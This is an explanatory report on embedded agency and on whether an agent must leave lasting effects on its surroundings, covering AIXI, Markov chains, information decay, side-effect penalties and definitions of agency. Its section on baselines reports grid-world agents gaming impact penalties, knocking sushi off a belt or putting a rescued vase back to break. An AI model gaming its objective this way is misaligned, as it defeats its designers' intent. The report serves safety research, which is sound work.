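# Embedded agency and lasting effects: how formal accounts relate an agent to its physical surroundings

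## Agents as part of the world they act in

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that senses, acts and pursues a goal, such as a chess program or a foraging animal. Most mathematical accounts treat the agent and its environment as two separate things connected by a channel. Physical agents aren't separate from their environment in this way. A cleaning robot's memory is a pattern of charge in the same world as the floor it sweeps, and heat or a technician can alter either. Embedded agency is the study of agents whose sensors, memory and decision process are parts of the world they act in.

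A theory of embedded agents has to specify which part of the world is the agent, which events count as its actions, and which later events count as effects of those actions. The answers bear on what this report calls the persistence requirement, the claim that something is an agent only if it has, or could have, a lasting effect on its surroundings. This claim is hard to state exactly, though it sounds almost trivial, and the older mathematics helps little because it assumes answers to the difficult parts.

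### The standard loop

The usual picture of an agent and its environment comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *Key Definitions* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) quotes Sutton and Barto's textbook, which defines the agent as the learner and decision maker and the environment as "everything outside the agent". The agent receives some representation of the environment's state, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new representation, and the cycle repeats.

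*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) formalizes this loop as two computing machines, the agent and the environment, that share two tapes. In cycle $k$, the agent writes an action on one tape. The environment reads it and writes a perception, consisting of an observation and a reward, on the other. The agent reads the perception, and cycle $k+1$ begins. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, may use the whole history of past actions and perceptions. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other can neither read nor write.

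AIXI is Hutter's formula for an ideal agent in this loop, one with unlimited computing power and no prior knowledge of its environment. In the notation that later writers use, it chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment. A universal computer $U$ runs it on the agent's actions $a$, and the sum includes the program only if it outputs exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in question. Its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the last cycle $m$. The alternating sums and maxima average over the possible observations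 and rewards and select the best action at each step.

When Hutter describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, he means only that it interacts with one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because it has a fixed policy that nothing in the environment overwrites. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him.

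The agent-environment loop can represent some kinds of damage, but not damage to the agent's policy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a set of study notes on reinforcement learning, uses the working rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, including a robot's motors and sensing hardware. Under this rule, when a robot's arm snaps, the agent stays intact and the environment changes, so the command to lift no longer lifts anything.

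The environment also cannot compute the agent. Every environment in AIXI's sum is a computable program, and AIXI is incomputable, so none of those programs could contain a working AIXI. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) states a related restriction: given the past and the action AIXI takes, the environment's response cannot depend on AIXI's policy, which includes what AIXI would have done in other cases.

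In the two-tape model, the agent affects its environment only through the action tape. A physical computer also warms the room and draws current from the grid while it computes. Either effect might matter to somebody, but the model cannot represent effects that are not actions.

Within these limits, Hutter's definition counts the same system as an agent no matter how long the effects of its actions last, or whether they have any. In one of his examples, the first action determines whether every later reward is 1 or 0. In what he calls passive environments, the agent's output has no influence on the environment, as when a program predicts the next item of a sequence that would have unfolded the same way regardless. The program's reward still depends on whether it guessed right. He also names "forgetful" environments, whose behaviour eventually becomes independent of the early history.

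### What embedding changes

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He is smart enough to hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Agents like Emmy lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these four features are entangled.

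Choosing the best action ordinarily means having a function from actions to outcomes and picking the action whose outcome scores highest. Emmy's first problem is that she has no such function. She will take only one action, and her taking it is one more fact about the world she is in.

The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent's knowledge of its own program can lead it to choose badly. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, wants only money, and knows its own source code. If it is certain that it will take the ten, the probability that it takes the five is zero, so calculating the expected payoff of the five by ordinary conditional probability means dividing zero by zero. An agent that reasons by logical proof can end up taking the five. Suppose its program searches for a proof that one bill leads to more money than the other, takes the five if it finds a proof in favour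 of the five, and otherwise takes the ten. If the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets five dollars, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" were provable, the agent would eventually find the proof and take the five. The first half of the sentence would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic a false premise ("the agent takes the ten") implies anything. The sentence's provability therefore implies its truth, and the agent can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove such an implication can also prove the sentence itself. Given enough time to search, the agent finds that proof and takes the five.

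One natural fix is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns what follows. Demski and Garrabrant grant that this works in many cases. But an action taken unpredictably can have different results from the same action taken habitually. They imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft but would certainly not hire a habitual thief. The interviewer is responding to the applicant's policy, and AIXI's framework rules out environments that do this.

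The difficulty matters beyond decision theory because an effect is the difference between what happens given an action and what would have happened given some stated alternative, the baseline. The five-and-ten agent misjudges what would have happened given the alternative. Someone studying the agent from outside can work this out more easily, by swapping in a different agent and seeing what changes. Demski and Garrabrant reply that anyone who can do this has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work".

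Being smaller than her world causes other problems for Emmy. A Bayesian reasoner starts with complete hypotheses about the world and discards those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy cannot store even one, because a complete model of her world would include a complete model of her. She has to think about tables and chairs rather than atoms, and predict the results of her own actions at that coarse level. A world much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, whether one of them controls both robots' actions or only its own depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

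Finally, the agent itself and everything else can change the agent's parts. Emmy can improve or damage her own reasoning, and processes inside her can come to work against her goals. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent's future self is another part of its environment, and that there is no deep difference between building a successor and staying the same over time. This complicates any account of lasting effects. A person who memorises a poem makes a durable physical change, but whether it is a change to that person's surroundings depends entirely on where the boundary between the two is drawn.

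Demski and Garrabrant do not define "agent". Their paper is, as they present it, an informal survey of obstacles. Emmy is an example, and the four features describe what embedding does to agents without saying what makes something an agent. They say that nobody can yet state what optimization is for an embedded agent without serious errors, leave open how to formalize "choosing", and note that there is no crisp line between agent and environment. The closest they come to a definition is a working description of "optimization" and "search" as any algorithm that one can naturally interpret as doing significant computational work to find an object that scores highly on some objective. That description concerns internal work, so a program that found the best chess move and never displayed it would seem to qualify. Demski and Garrabrant do mention an agent that "persists and learns over time",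 but the phrase refers to the agent's own persistence rather than to any lasting effect on other things.

The persistence requirement therefore does not come from this survey. The survey also has no finished theory behind it from which one could derive the requirement. Pace and Noosphere89's online encyclopedia entry, also titled *Embedded Agency*, describes the subject as "not a fully formalized research agenda". There are formal repairs of AIXI, however, and several treat the agent's actions as products of the same laws that produce its perceptions.

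### The world as a set of variables

In formal terms, the world can be described by a list of variables, and the agent is some of those variables. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) treat the agent's sensors, policy and actuators as a subset of the environment's state. They call an agent sensitive to a part of that state if the part can change how the sensors, policy or actuators work. Sensitivity comes in degrees. Rewards alter the policy of an ordinary simulated learner, but its learning algorithm and set of possible actions are usually insulated from the simulation, whereas a living organism has no insulated parts.

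The word "environment" is now ambiguous, because here it includes the agent. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) avoid this ambiguity by calling the agent and environment together a "universe", and they call the standard picture "decoupled agency". This section uses simpler terms, with "world" meaning everything, including the agent, and "surroundings" meaning everything except the agent.

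In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use Conway's Game of Life to illustrate the kind of world that can contain an agent. Life is an infinite grid of black and white cells, and a fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Their embedded agent consists of three finite portions of such a world, one for inputs, one for outputs and one for internal memory. The world's own rule produces the outputs and updates the memory. They offer Life as proof that such worlds exist and do not suggest programming an agent in it.

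A state is the value of every variable at one moment; in Life, one complete colouring of the grid. A trajectory is one complete history of states, like a film of the grid from the first frame to the last. A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, s_{t-1}, \ldots, s_0) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$$

Snakes and ladders is a Markov chain because the next square depends only on the present square and the die, however the counter got there. Conway's Game of Life is a special case in which the next state is certain. Hutter's loop also becomes a Markov chain once the state includes everything on the tapes and the internal condition of both machines, even though a perception may depend on the whole history.

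In a Markov chain, the past affects the future only through the present state. So if an agent's action today makes a difference a year from now, some variable in the agent or its surroundings must carry that difference at every moment in between.

Mutual information measures how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

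The mutual information between an agent's action and the later state of its surroundings does not always measure the agent's effect on them. A perfect record of a fair coin toss shares one bit of information with the toss, a record that is wrong 11 per cent of the time shares about half a bit, and the toss of an unrelated coin shares none. If a caretaker switches on a lamp every evening, the mutual information between the caretaker's action and the lamp's state is zero, because learning what the caretaker did adds nothing to what you already knew. Yet the lamp would be dark without the caretaker. Two variables can also share information when neither affects the other, because a third affects both.

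### Three readings of the persistence requirement

With this vocabulary the requirement splits into three claims. Let $a$ be the action an agent takes at time $t$ and $b$ the baseline. Let $E_{t+n}(a)$ be the state of the surroundings $n$ steps later, at some stated level of description, if the agent does $a$. (Where chance plays a part, compare probabilities instead of single states.)

On the actual-effect reading, an agent must actually take some action $a$ that leaves the environment in a different state at time $t+n$ than the baseline $b$ would, so that $E_{t+n}(a) \neq E_{t+n}(b)$. If the baseline is a shut valve, a sprinkler controller that keeps its valve shut through a wet summer does not meet this condition.

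The capacity reading requires only that the agent could leave a difference, meaning that $E_{t+n}$ differs between at least two actions open to it. The controller now meets the requirement, because it could have flooded the lawn. Anything that has an actual effect also has this capacity, provided that the baseline is something it could have done. Christov-Moore and colleagues discuss a quantity of this sort called empowerment, which is an agent's capacity to influence the variety of future states of its environment. It falls to zero once every action leads to the same state, as in death. But they do not make empowerment a condition of agency. Their working definition requires an agent to realize its actions in the environment, which implies some outward effect but no minimum duration.

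The return-effect reading concerns the agent's own input at the later time, $X_{t+n}$, and requires that $X_{t+n}(a) \neq X_{t+n}(b)$. An automatic beacon that switches on at dusk and sends a radio signal into space alters its surroundings for as long as the signal travels, but if its only sensor registers daylight, the signal never affects its input. Hutter's sequence predictor is the reverse case, because its guesses affect the reward it receives but leave the sequence unchanged.

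The textbook section *1.3 Agents Situated in Environments* counts a thermostat as a simple agent, and this example shows why the choice of interpretation matters. By switching the heating on and off, the thermostat changes the temperature it will measure a few minutes later, which is a clear return effect. But its effect on the room may not last. If someone switches it off in the evening, the room may be as cold by morning as if it had never had a thermostat.

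## What makes an effect lasting

Whether an effect counts as lasting depends on how long one waits before checking for it, the baseline used for comparison, where one draws the agent's boundary, and how finely one describes the result. For example, if a woman walks along a beach at low tide, her footprints are still visible after an hour, but the sea has erased them by the next morning. Her walk has a lasting effect if one checks after an hour, but not if one checks after a day.

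Whether a woman's walk along a beach has a lasting effect also depends on what the walk is compared with, how finely the beach is described, and where the agent's boundary is drawn. She marked the sand compared with staying at home, but made hardly any difference, even an hour later, compared with sending her sister along the same path in the same boots. If the description covers every grain, the beach still differs the next morning, because the waves picked up grains from slightly different places and dropped them in different places. The walk also gave her a blister, which is part of the agent if the boundary runs along her skin. If only her nervous system counts as the agent, the blister is in her surroundings, where it outlasts the footprints.

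In symbols, let $E_{t+n}(a)$ now be the state of the surroundings in full detail, $n$ steps after action $a$, and let $g$ be the description, a function that gives the same value to all the detailed states it treats as alike. Relative to a baseline $b$, the action has a lasting effect if

$$g(E_{t+n}(a)) \neq g(E_{t+n}(b))$$

The test depends on the boundary between the agent and its surroundings because $E$ leaves out the agent's own variables. An effect can fail this test at one time and pass it later. For example, when someone buries an acorn, a passer-by would notice no difference until the spring, although a fully detailed description of the surroundings would include one from the start.

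### How differences disappear

A physical law is deterministic if each state of the world has only one possible successor, and reversible if each state also has only one possible predecessor. Under a law with both properties, such as those of classical mechanics, two different states can never lead to the same state. So if an action makes any difference to the world, the world's exact state will always differ from what it would otherwise have been. The difference can move, however, so an agent could in principle put every particle of its surroundings back in place, as long as something in the agent, such as its memory, ended up different instead.

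Most differences vanish at a coarse level. Suppose the air in two identical sealed, insulated boxes is stirred equally hard, clockwise in one and counterclockwise in the other. After a few minutes both swirls have died out and the boxes have the same temperature and pressure, although almost every molecule is in a different place than it would have been if the air had been stirred the other way. Both boxes are slightly warmer than a box of still air, and with perfect insulation they stay warmer. At this level, stirring the air therefore has a lasting effect, but the direction of stirring does not.

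Soares (2023), in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, imagines predicting the velocity of one numbered particle in a box of gas after a long time. Someone who knew the starting state precisely enough and could compute the whole history would get it right. Anyone with much less information or computing power could do no better than the standard statistical spread of velocities in a gas, which depends only on the average energy. Soares describes a "vast barren plateau" between these two predictions, where extra intelligence does not help.

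A coarse description does not hide every small difference, though. Small differences grow in a chaotic system, and Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that they can change coarse features such as the weather.

Conway's Game of Life is deterministic but not reversible. A black cell stays black if it has two or three black neighbours, and a white cell turns black if it has exactly three. A two-by-two block of black cells therefore never changes if left alone. If an agent whitens one corner, the other three cells stay black, and the corner turns black again on the next step because it has three black neighbours. Unless the damage affected something else on the grid, the grid is now identical to one where the block was never damaged, and even a complete description of each would be the same. In reversible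 physics, the difference would still exist, though it could become too fine for a given description to include.

### A bit that decays

Chance can also wear a difference away gradually. Suppose an agent sets one bit in its surroundings to 0 or 1, and at every later step the bit flips with probability 0.1. Let $p_n$ be the probability that after $n$ steps it has the value the agent gave it. It has that value either because it had it a step earlier and did not flip, or because it had the other value and did:

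$$p_n = 0.9\,p_{n-1} + 0.1\,(1-p_{n-1}) = 0.8\,p_{n-1} + 0.1$$

The distance between $p_n$ and one half shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each step. Since $p_0 = 1$, this gives

$$p_n = \frac{1 + 0.8^n}{2}$$

If the agent chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, the mutual information between its choice and the bit is

$$I_n = 1 + p_n \log_2 p_n + (1-p_n)\log_2(1-p_n)$$

| Steps | Probability of the original value | Information left (bits) |
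|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.506 | 0.0001 |

The information never reaches zero, so without a threshold the effect would last forever. If "lasting" means at least half a bit remains, the effect lasts one step. It lasts nine steps with a threshold of a hundredth of a bit, and thirty steps with a threshold of a millionth.

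These figures depend on the agent choosing at random. An agent that always sets the bit to 1 shares no information with it, for the same reason that the caretaker shared none with the lamp, but the agent still affects the bit. Setting the bit to 1 rather than 0 raises the probability of finding a 1 $n$ steps later by $0.8^n$, which is 0.33 for five steps and 0.11 for ten.

How long the bit survives depends on the surroundings as much as on the agent. Day and Barrett (2012), in *The Ising ferromagnet as a self-correcting physical memory*, simulated a bit stored in the Ising model of a magnet, a line or grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Neighbouring magnets tend to line up, while heat flips them at random. Adding magnets to a line did not make the bit last longer, but on a two-dimensional grid below a critical temperature, the storage time grew exponentially with the size of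 the grid.

In *Information Storage in the Stochastic Ising Model*, Goldfeld, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2018) study the maximum of $I(X_0;X_t)$ over all ways of choosing the starting state, which is the most information that state can carry to time $t$. This maximum fits the capacity reading of the persistence requirement because it measures what an agent could leave behind. They show that at zero temperature, a grid of $n$ tiny magnets can store on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ bits forever in striped patterns. In a stripe at least two rows wide, each magnet agrees with most of its neighbours, so nothing pushes it to flip.

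### What would have happened otherwise

Much of the detailed work on baselines comes from AI safety, where researchers want to train systems that finish a task without damaging things. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the reward at each step, proportional to the deviation $d(s_t; s'_t)$ between the current state $s_t$ and a baseline state $s'_t$. They tested three baselines on small grid worlds and scored the results from 0 (the behaviour they wanted to avoid) to 1 (the best possible behaviour).

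If the baseline is the starting state, every change since then counts as an effect of the agent, whatever caused it. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a clock, whose moving hands would count. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it, while the agent walks to a goal square. With this baseline, two of their deviation measures led the agent to knock the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it, and it scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The same baseline also misses effects where the agent prevents a change. If the agent saves a vase from breaking, the vase is still whole, as it was at the start, so no effect is counted.

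The inaction baseline is the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the eaten sushi no longer counts as the agent's effect. In another test world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls. The vase would have broken without the agent, so saving it counts as an effect at every later step. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent therefore took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back to break. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes a related problem, in which an agent that has already done something drastic has a reason to reverse it, whatever harm the reversal does.

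These objections apply to penalizing effects, so they don't apply to a persistence requirement, which penalizes nothing. Used only to measure effects, the inaction baseline correctly counts the vase's survival as the agent's effect, because the agent did save it. Its weakness is that "doing nothing" can mean two things. Lindner and colleagues note that some researchers compare the world with one in which the agent was never switched on, while others compare it with one in which the agent is present but idle. A robot standing still in a corridor blocks the way, which counts as an effect under the first comparison but not under the second.

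Chaos causes a different problem, because almost any action makes the later state differ in detail from the baseline. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of test worlds for side effects, therefore samples many possible outcomes with and without the agent's actions and compares the two distributions. Lindner and colleagues propose a similar comparison for the penalty itself, averaging over all disturbances that do not come from the agent.

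The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Each effect counts once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its rescue of the vase. However, directly comparing the actual state with the baseline misses delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both states forward with the agent idle and compare the two futures. With this change, the stepwise baseline avoided both the sushi and the vase problems.

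Predicting these futures also requires an assumption about what the agent does in the meantime. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops. If it does nothing more, the wind will knock over a vase, so the broken vase counts as an effect of opening the door, even if the agent then closes the door and the vase survives. The opposite error occurs when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues observe that if a car on a winding road would crash as soon as its driver stopped steering, then spilling coffee in it doesn't count as an effect, because the baseline already includes the crash. Comparing $E_{t+n}(a)$ with $E_{t+n}(b)$ likewise requires specifying what the agent does between $t$ and $t+n$.

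### Whether the agent can undo it

Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by asking which states the agent can still bring about. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes slow routes count for less. With $\gamma_r = 1$ speed doesn't matter, and reachability is the best probability of ever arriving.

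The simplest measure of irreversibility is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It takes its maximum value as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. In a world where the agent has to push a box out of its way, an agent with this penalty shoved the box into a corner, from which nothing can retrieve it, and scored 0 under every baseline. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

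$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

With this measure the agent took the slightly longer route and left the box where it could still move it.

Suppose an agent can break three vases but not mend them, and $\gamma_r = 1$. There are eight combinations of whole and broken vases, and the agent can reach all of them while every vase is whole. Breaking one vase puts four combinations out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all three leaves only one combination within reach, for a penalty of 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but breaking the first vase adds more to it than breaking the other two together. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them.

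Relative reachability differs from empowerment, which is the highest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the future state. If an action puts one state out of reach and brings another within reach, empowerment can stay the same, but relative reachability still reflects the loss because the first state is less reachable than in the baseline.

Later work considers what the agent could still achieve rather than which states it can reach. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards the agent for keeping the ability to perform tasks it might receive later. Turner and colleagues measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on their method, using a fixed baseline action.

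An effect can be lasting without being irreversible. A door left open in an abandoned house may stay open for decades, though anyone beside it could close it at any moment. Which states an agent can reach also depends on its abilities, so breaking a vase removes fewer reachable states for an agent that can glue it back together.

### What survives over long distances

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth tries to characterize which information survives a long chain of causes. Wentworth starts from the children's game in which each player whispers a message to the next. Let $M_0$ be the original message and $M_1, M_2, \ldots$ the later ones. In a physical system, the messages can be successive shells of air around a hot toaster, or snapshots of a box of gas at successive times. The theorem assumes that the messages form a Markov chain, so any information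 in $M_0$ that bears on a later message has to pass through every message in between.

Information about $M_0$ can then only stay the same or shrink from one layer to the next:

$$I(M_0;M_1) \geq I(M_0;M_2) \geq I(M_0;M_3) \geq \cdots \geq 0$$

The information that layer $n$ carries about the original message never rises and cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. The theorem describes what carries the information that remains. Let $f_n(M_n) = P(M_0 \mid M_n)$, the probabilities that somebody who knew layer $n$ should assign to the possible original messages. This summary contains everything in $M_n that bears on $M_0$. In the limit of large $n$, it stops changing from one layer to the next, so $f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint between neighbouring layers. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) give a full proof in *Natural Abstractions*.

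For the box of gas, Wentworth's constraints are conservation laws. Chaos scrambles the positions and velocities of the molecules, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same from each snapshot to the next. For the decaying bit, $f_n$ assigns probability $p_n$ to one value and $1-p_n$ to the other. Both probabilities tend to one half, so the constraint holds in the limit but gives no information about the bit's initial value. In a reversible deterministic world described in full detail, $f_n$ identifies $M_0$ exactly at every step, so no information is lost. All three cases satisfy the theorem, so we need to know the dynamics to tell how much information survives.

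Wentworth sums up the result in a heading, "Information Not Perfectly Conserved Is Completely Lost", and then gives an exception. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Each cut adds a random error with a standard deviation of one millimetre. No single string stays accurate, but the number of strings doubles each round, so the standard deviation of the error in their average levels off at one millimetre. The average therefore preserves the original length to that accuracy indefinitely, although no round reproduces the previous average exactly. In the appendix to *Natural Abstractions*, Chan and colleagues warn that people who know the theorem only from summaries are likely to miss this.

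They also reject a stronger claim that Wentworth had drawn from the theorem, that distant parts of a system interact only through a small number of quantities, because the theorem places no limit on the size of the summary. Wentworth accepted this in his reply to their review, writing that he had been overexcited and that the claim is arguably "not true in general at all". Another of their criticisms is that someone has to choose the layers. A different choice can give a different summary, and there is no theory of which choice is right.

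A commenter on the original post, under the heading *Uncharitable Summary*, finds the mathematics "pretty tautological": the best prediction of $M_0$ contains all the information needed to predict $M_0$, and nobody can keep losing information forever. Another objects that people recover lost information all the time, for instance by asking a speaker to repeat something a week later. But the speaker's memory held the information all week, so a layer must include that memory to satisfy the Markov assumption, and a layer that includes it has not lost the information. The objection shows how much each layer has to contain before the theorem applies.

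The most damaging objection is that the theorem concerns an infinite limit, while the effects people care about are finite. Soares argues that it tells us nothing useful about finite cases, and Wentworth conceded in the discussion that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the theorem to them. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives an exact finite version, but it requires two neighbouring layers to contain exactly the same amount of information about $M_0$, a condition the decaying bit never satisfies. *Natural Latents* (2025), a later paper in this line of work, instead states approximate conditions for a finite list of variables.

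Chan and colleagues use a rotating gear to illustrate the problem. Its speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise has erased its effect in another galaxy, or by the time the universe runs down. If "lasting" in the persistence requirement meant lasting forever, setting a gear turning would not count.

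## Whether an agent must leave a lasting effect

Most definitions of an agent don't specify how long its effects must last. Many require that it be able to affect its surroundings, some require that it affect its own later input, and at least one requires that its changes persist.

### Definitions that require an effect

In the 1990s programmers called many kinds of software "agents". *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) tried to separate agents from ordinary programs. One textbook definition it reviewed, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser object that if taking in data counts as sensing and putting out data counts as acting, every program is an agent. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses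 it, and acts on it over time. The system must act to further its own agenda, and its actions must influence what it senses later.

A payroll program is not an agent under this definition, because its output would not normally affect what it senses later. It also runs once and then waits until someone calls it again, so it doesn't act over time. An ordinary spell checker usually fails for the same reasons, but one that corrected mistakes as the user typed might be an agent. A bacterium qualifies, and so does a thermostat, about which Franklin and Graesser remark that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". A robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in an environment without light, but it could be one in a lit room. Franklin and Graesser conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on its environment.

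This definition imposes the return-effect reading of the persistence requirement. An agent's actions must affect what it later senses, however briefly, but they need not have a lasting effect on its surroundings. A payroll program's payments may stay in people's bank accounts for years, but the program is not an agent because the payments don't affect what it later senses. A thermostat is an agent, though the warmth it produces may be gone by morning. A robot that can't sense anything in the dark is not an agent there, though it could still roll into a vase and break it. Franklin and Graesser blur this distinction when they say that an agent's current actions "may" affect its later sensing, then explain this as the actions affecting the environment. The word "may" also suggests that an agent only needs to be able to affect its later sensing.

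Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, does require an agent to have lasting effects. Bent complains that AI researchers now use the word for very different things. At one conference, one paper applied it to a hierarchy of language models that make medical decisions, and another to simulated learners that play hide and seek. Bent argues that, as a result, tests of "agents" measure different things, researchers struggle to reproduce each other's work, and governments may base policy on obsolete or incomplete definitions.

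Bent proposes three minimum criteria for agency. An agent must be capable of actions that "meaningfully and persistently alter" its environment, in ways that other parts of the system or outside observers can detect. It must pursue goals that adapt to the environment, by planning and acting in several steps. And it must have a representation of the environment that persists between interactions and influences its decisions. Bent then grades the systems that qualify on five scales: environmental interaction, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy.

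"Capable of" means that an agent needs only the ability to make a persistent change, but Bent doesn't say how long a change must last to be persistent. Simple chatbots, basic classifiers and static expert systems fail the criteria, while a language model with access to outside tools may pass, depending on how its builders set it up. A standard robot vacuum cleaner passes, although its effect on the floor is temporary. So do the characters of Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants run on language models, although everything they change is inside a sandbox program. These examples suggest that "persistently" is a weak requirement. A plain thermostat would presumably fail because it doesn't plan, rather than because its effects fade.

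Bent derives the criteria from recurring themes in earlier work and gives no separate argument for persistence. Bent answers three objections, none of which concerns persistence. The first is that a strict definition might stifle creativity, and Bent replies that the present breadth of the word "agent" already hinders discussion. The second is that five scales oversimplify, and Bent replies that others can add more. The third is that nobody can impose terminology on a decentralized field, and Bent replies that researchers are free to adopt the framework if they find it useful.

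Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat the duration of effects as a matter of degree. One of their four dimensions of agency is efficacy, the ability to perceive an environment and causally affect it. An agent with minor impact typically has localized and temporary effects. One with intermediate impact can make "substantial and enduring" changes, sometimes creating a new equilibrium that would not have arisen naturally. One with comprehensive impact approaches full control of its environment.

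Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine these levels with the kind of environment. Simulated environments are often resettable. In mediated environments, the system affects the physical world only through people who act on its output. In physical environments, it acts directly, and nobody can simply reset the changes. The scale runs from E.0 to E.5, and comprehensive control of a simulation scores E.3, the same as minor impact in the physical world. Temporary effects are therefore enough for agency, and enduring ones raise the score. The account is less consistent at the bottom of the scale, where the lowest level describes an "AI agent" that can only observe, even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that an entity unable to influence an environment is not an agent.

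### The agent's own persistence

In definitions of an agent, persistence often means that the agent itself keeps running. Franklin and Graesser quote a 1994 definition by three researchers at Apple, for whom an agent is a "persistent software entity dedicated to a specific purpose". For them, persistence distinguished agents from subroutines, which are parts of a program that run when called and then stop. Bent's summary of Russell and Norvig also lists persisting over a prolonged period among the characteristics of an agent. Bent's criterion of persistent effects may come partly from this older idea, but it concerns whether the agent's effects last rather than whether the agent does.

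More recent work distinguishes an agent's persistence from the lasting effects of its actions. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls agentic systems persistent because they operate over extended periods and accumulate state and experience. He also says that their actions frequently have effects that may be hard or impossible to undo, which describes many agents but does not define them. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe systems along three independent dimensions. Delegated authority concerns which changes a system may initiate and who must authorize them. Temporal persistence concerns whether goals, memory, credentials and obligations survive from one step or episode to the next. Environmental coupling concerns how directly actions affect the environment, from resettable simulations to shared physical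 spaces where changes are difficult to reverse. They point out that a short software call may affect a live bank, while an apparently endless virtual landscape may run in a resettable simulator.

The payroll program and the thermostat show that neither the persistence of a system nor the persistence of its effects implies the other. The program stops after each run, but the payments it made remain in effect. The thermostat may run for thirty years without having any effect that lasts a day.

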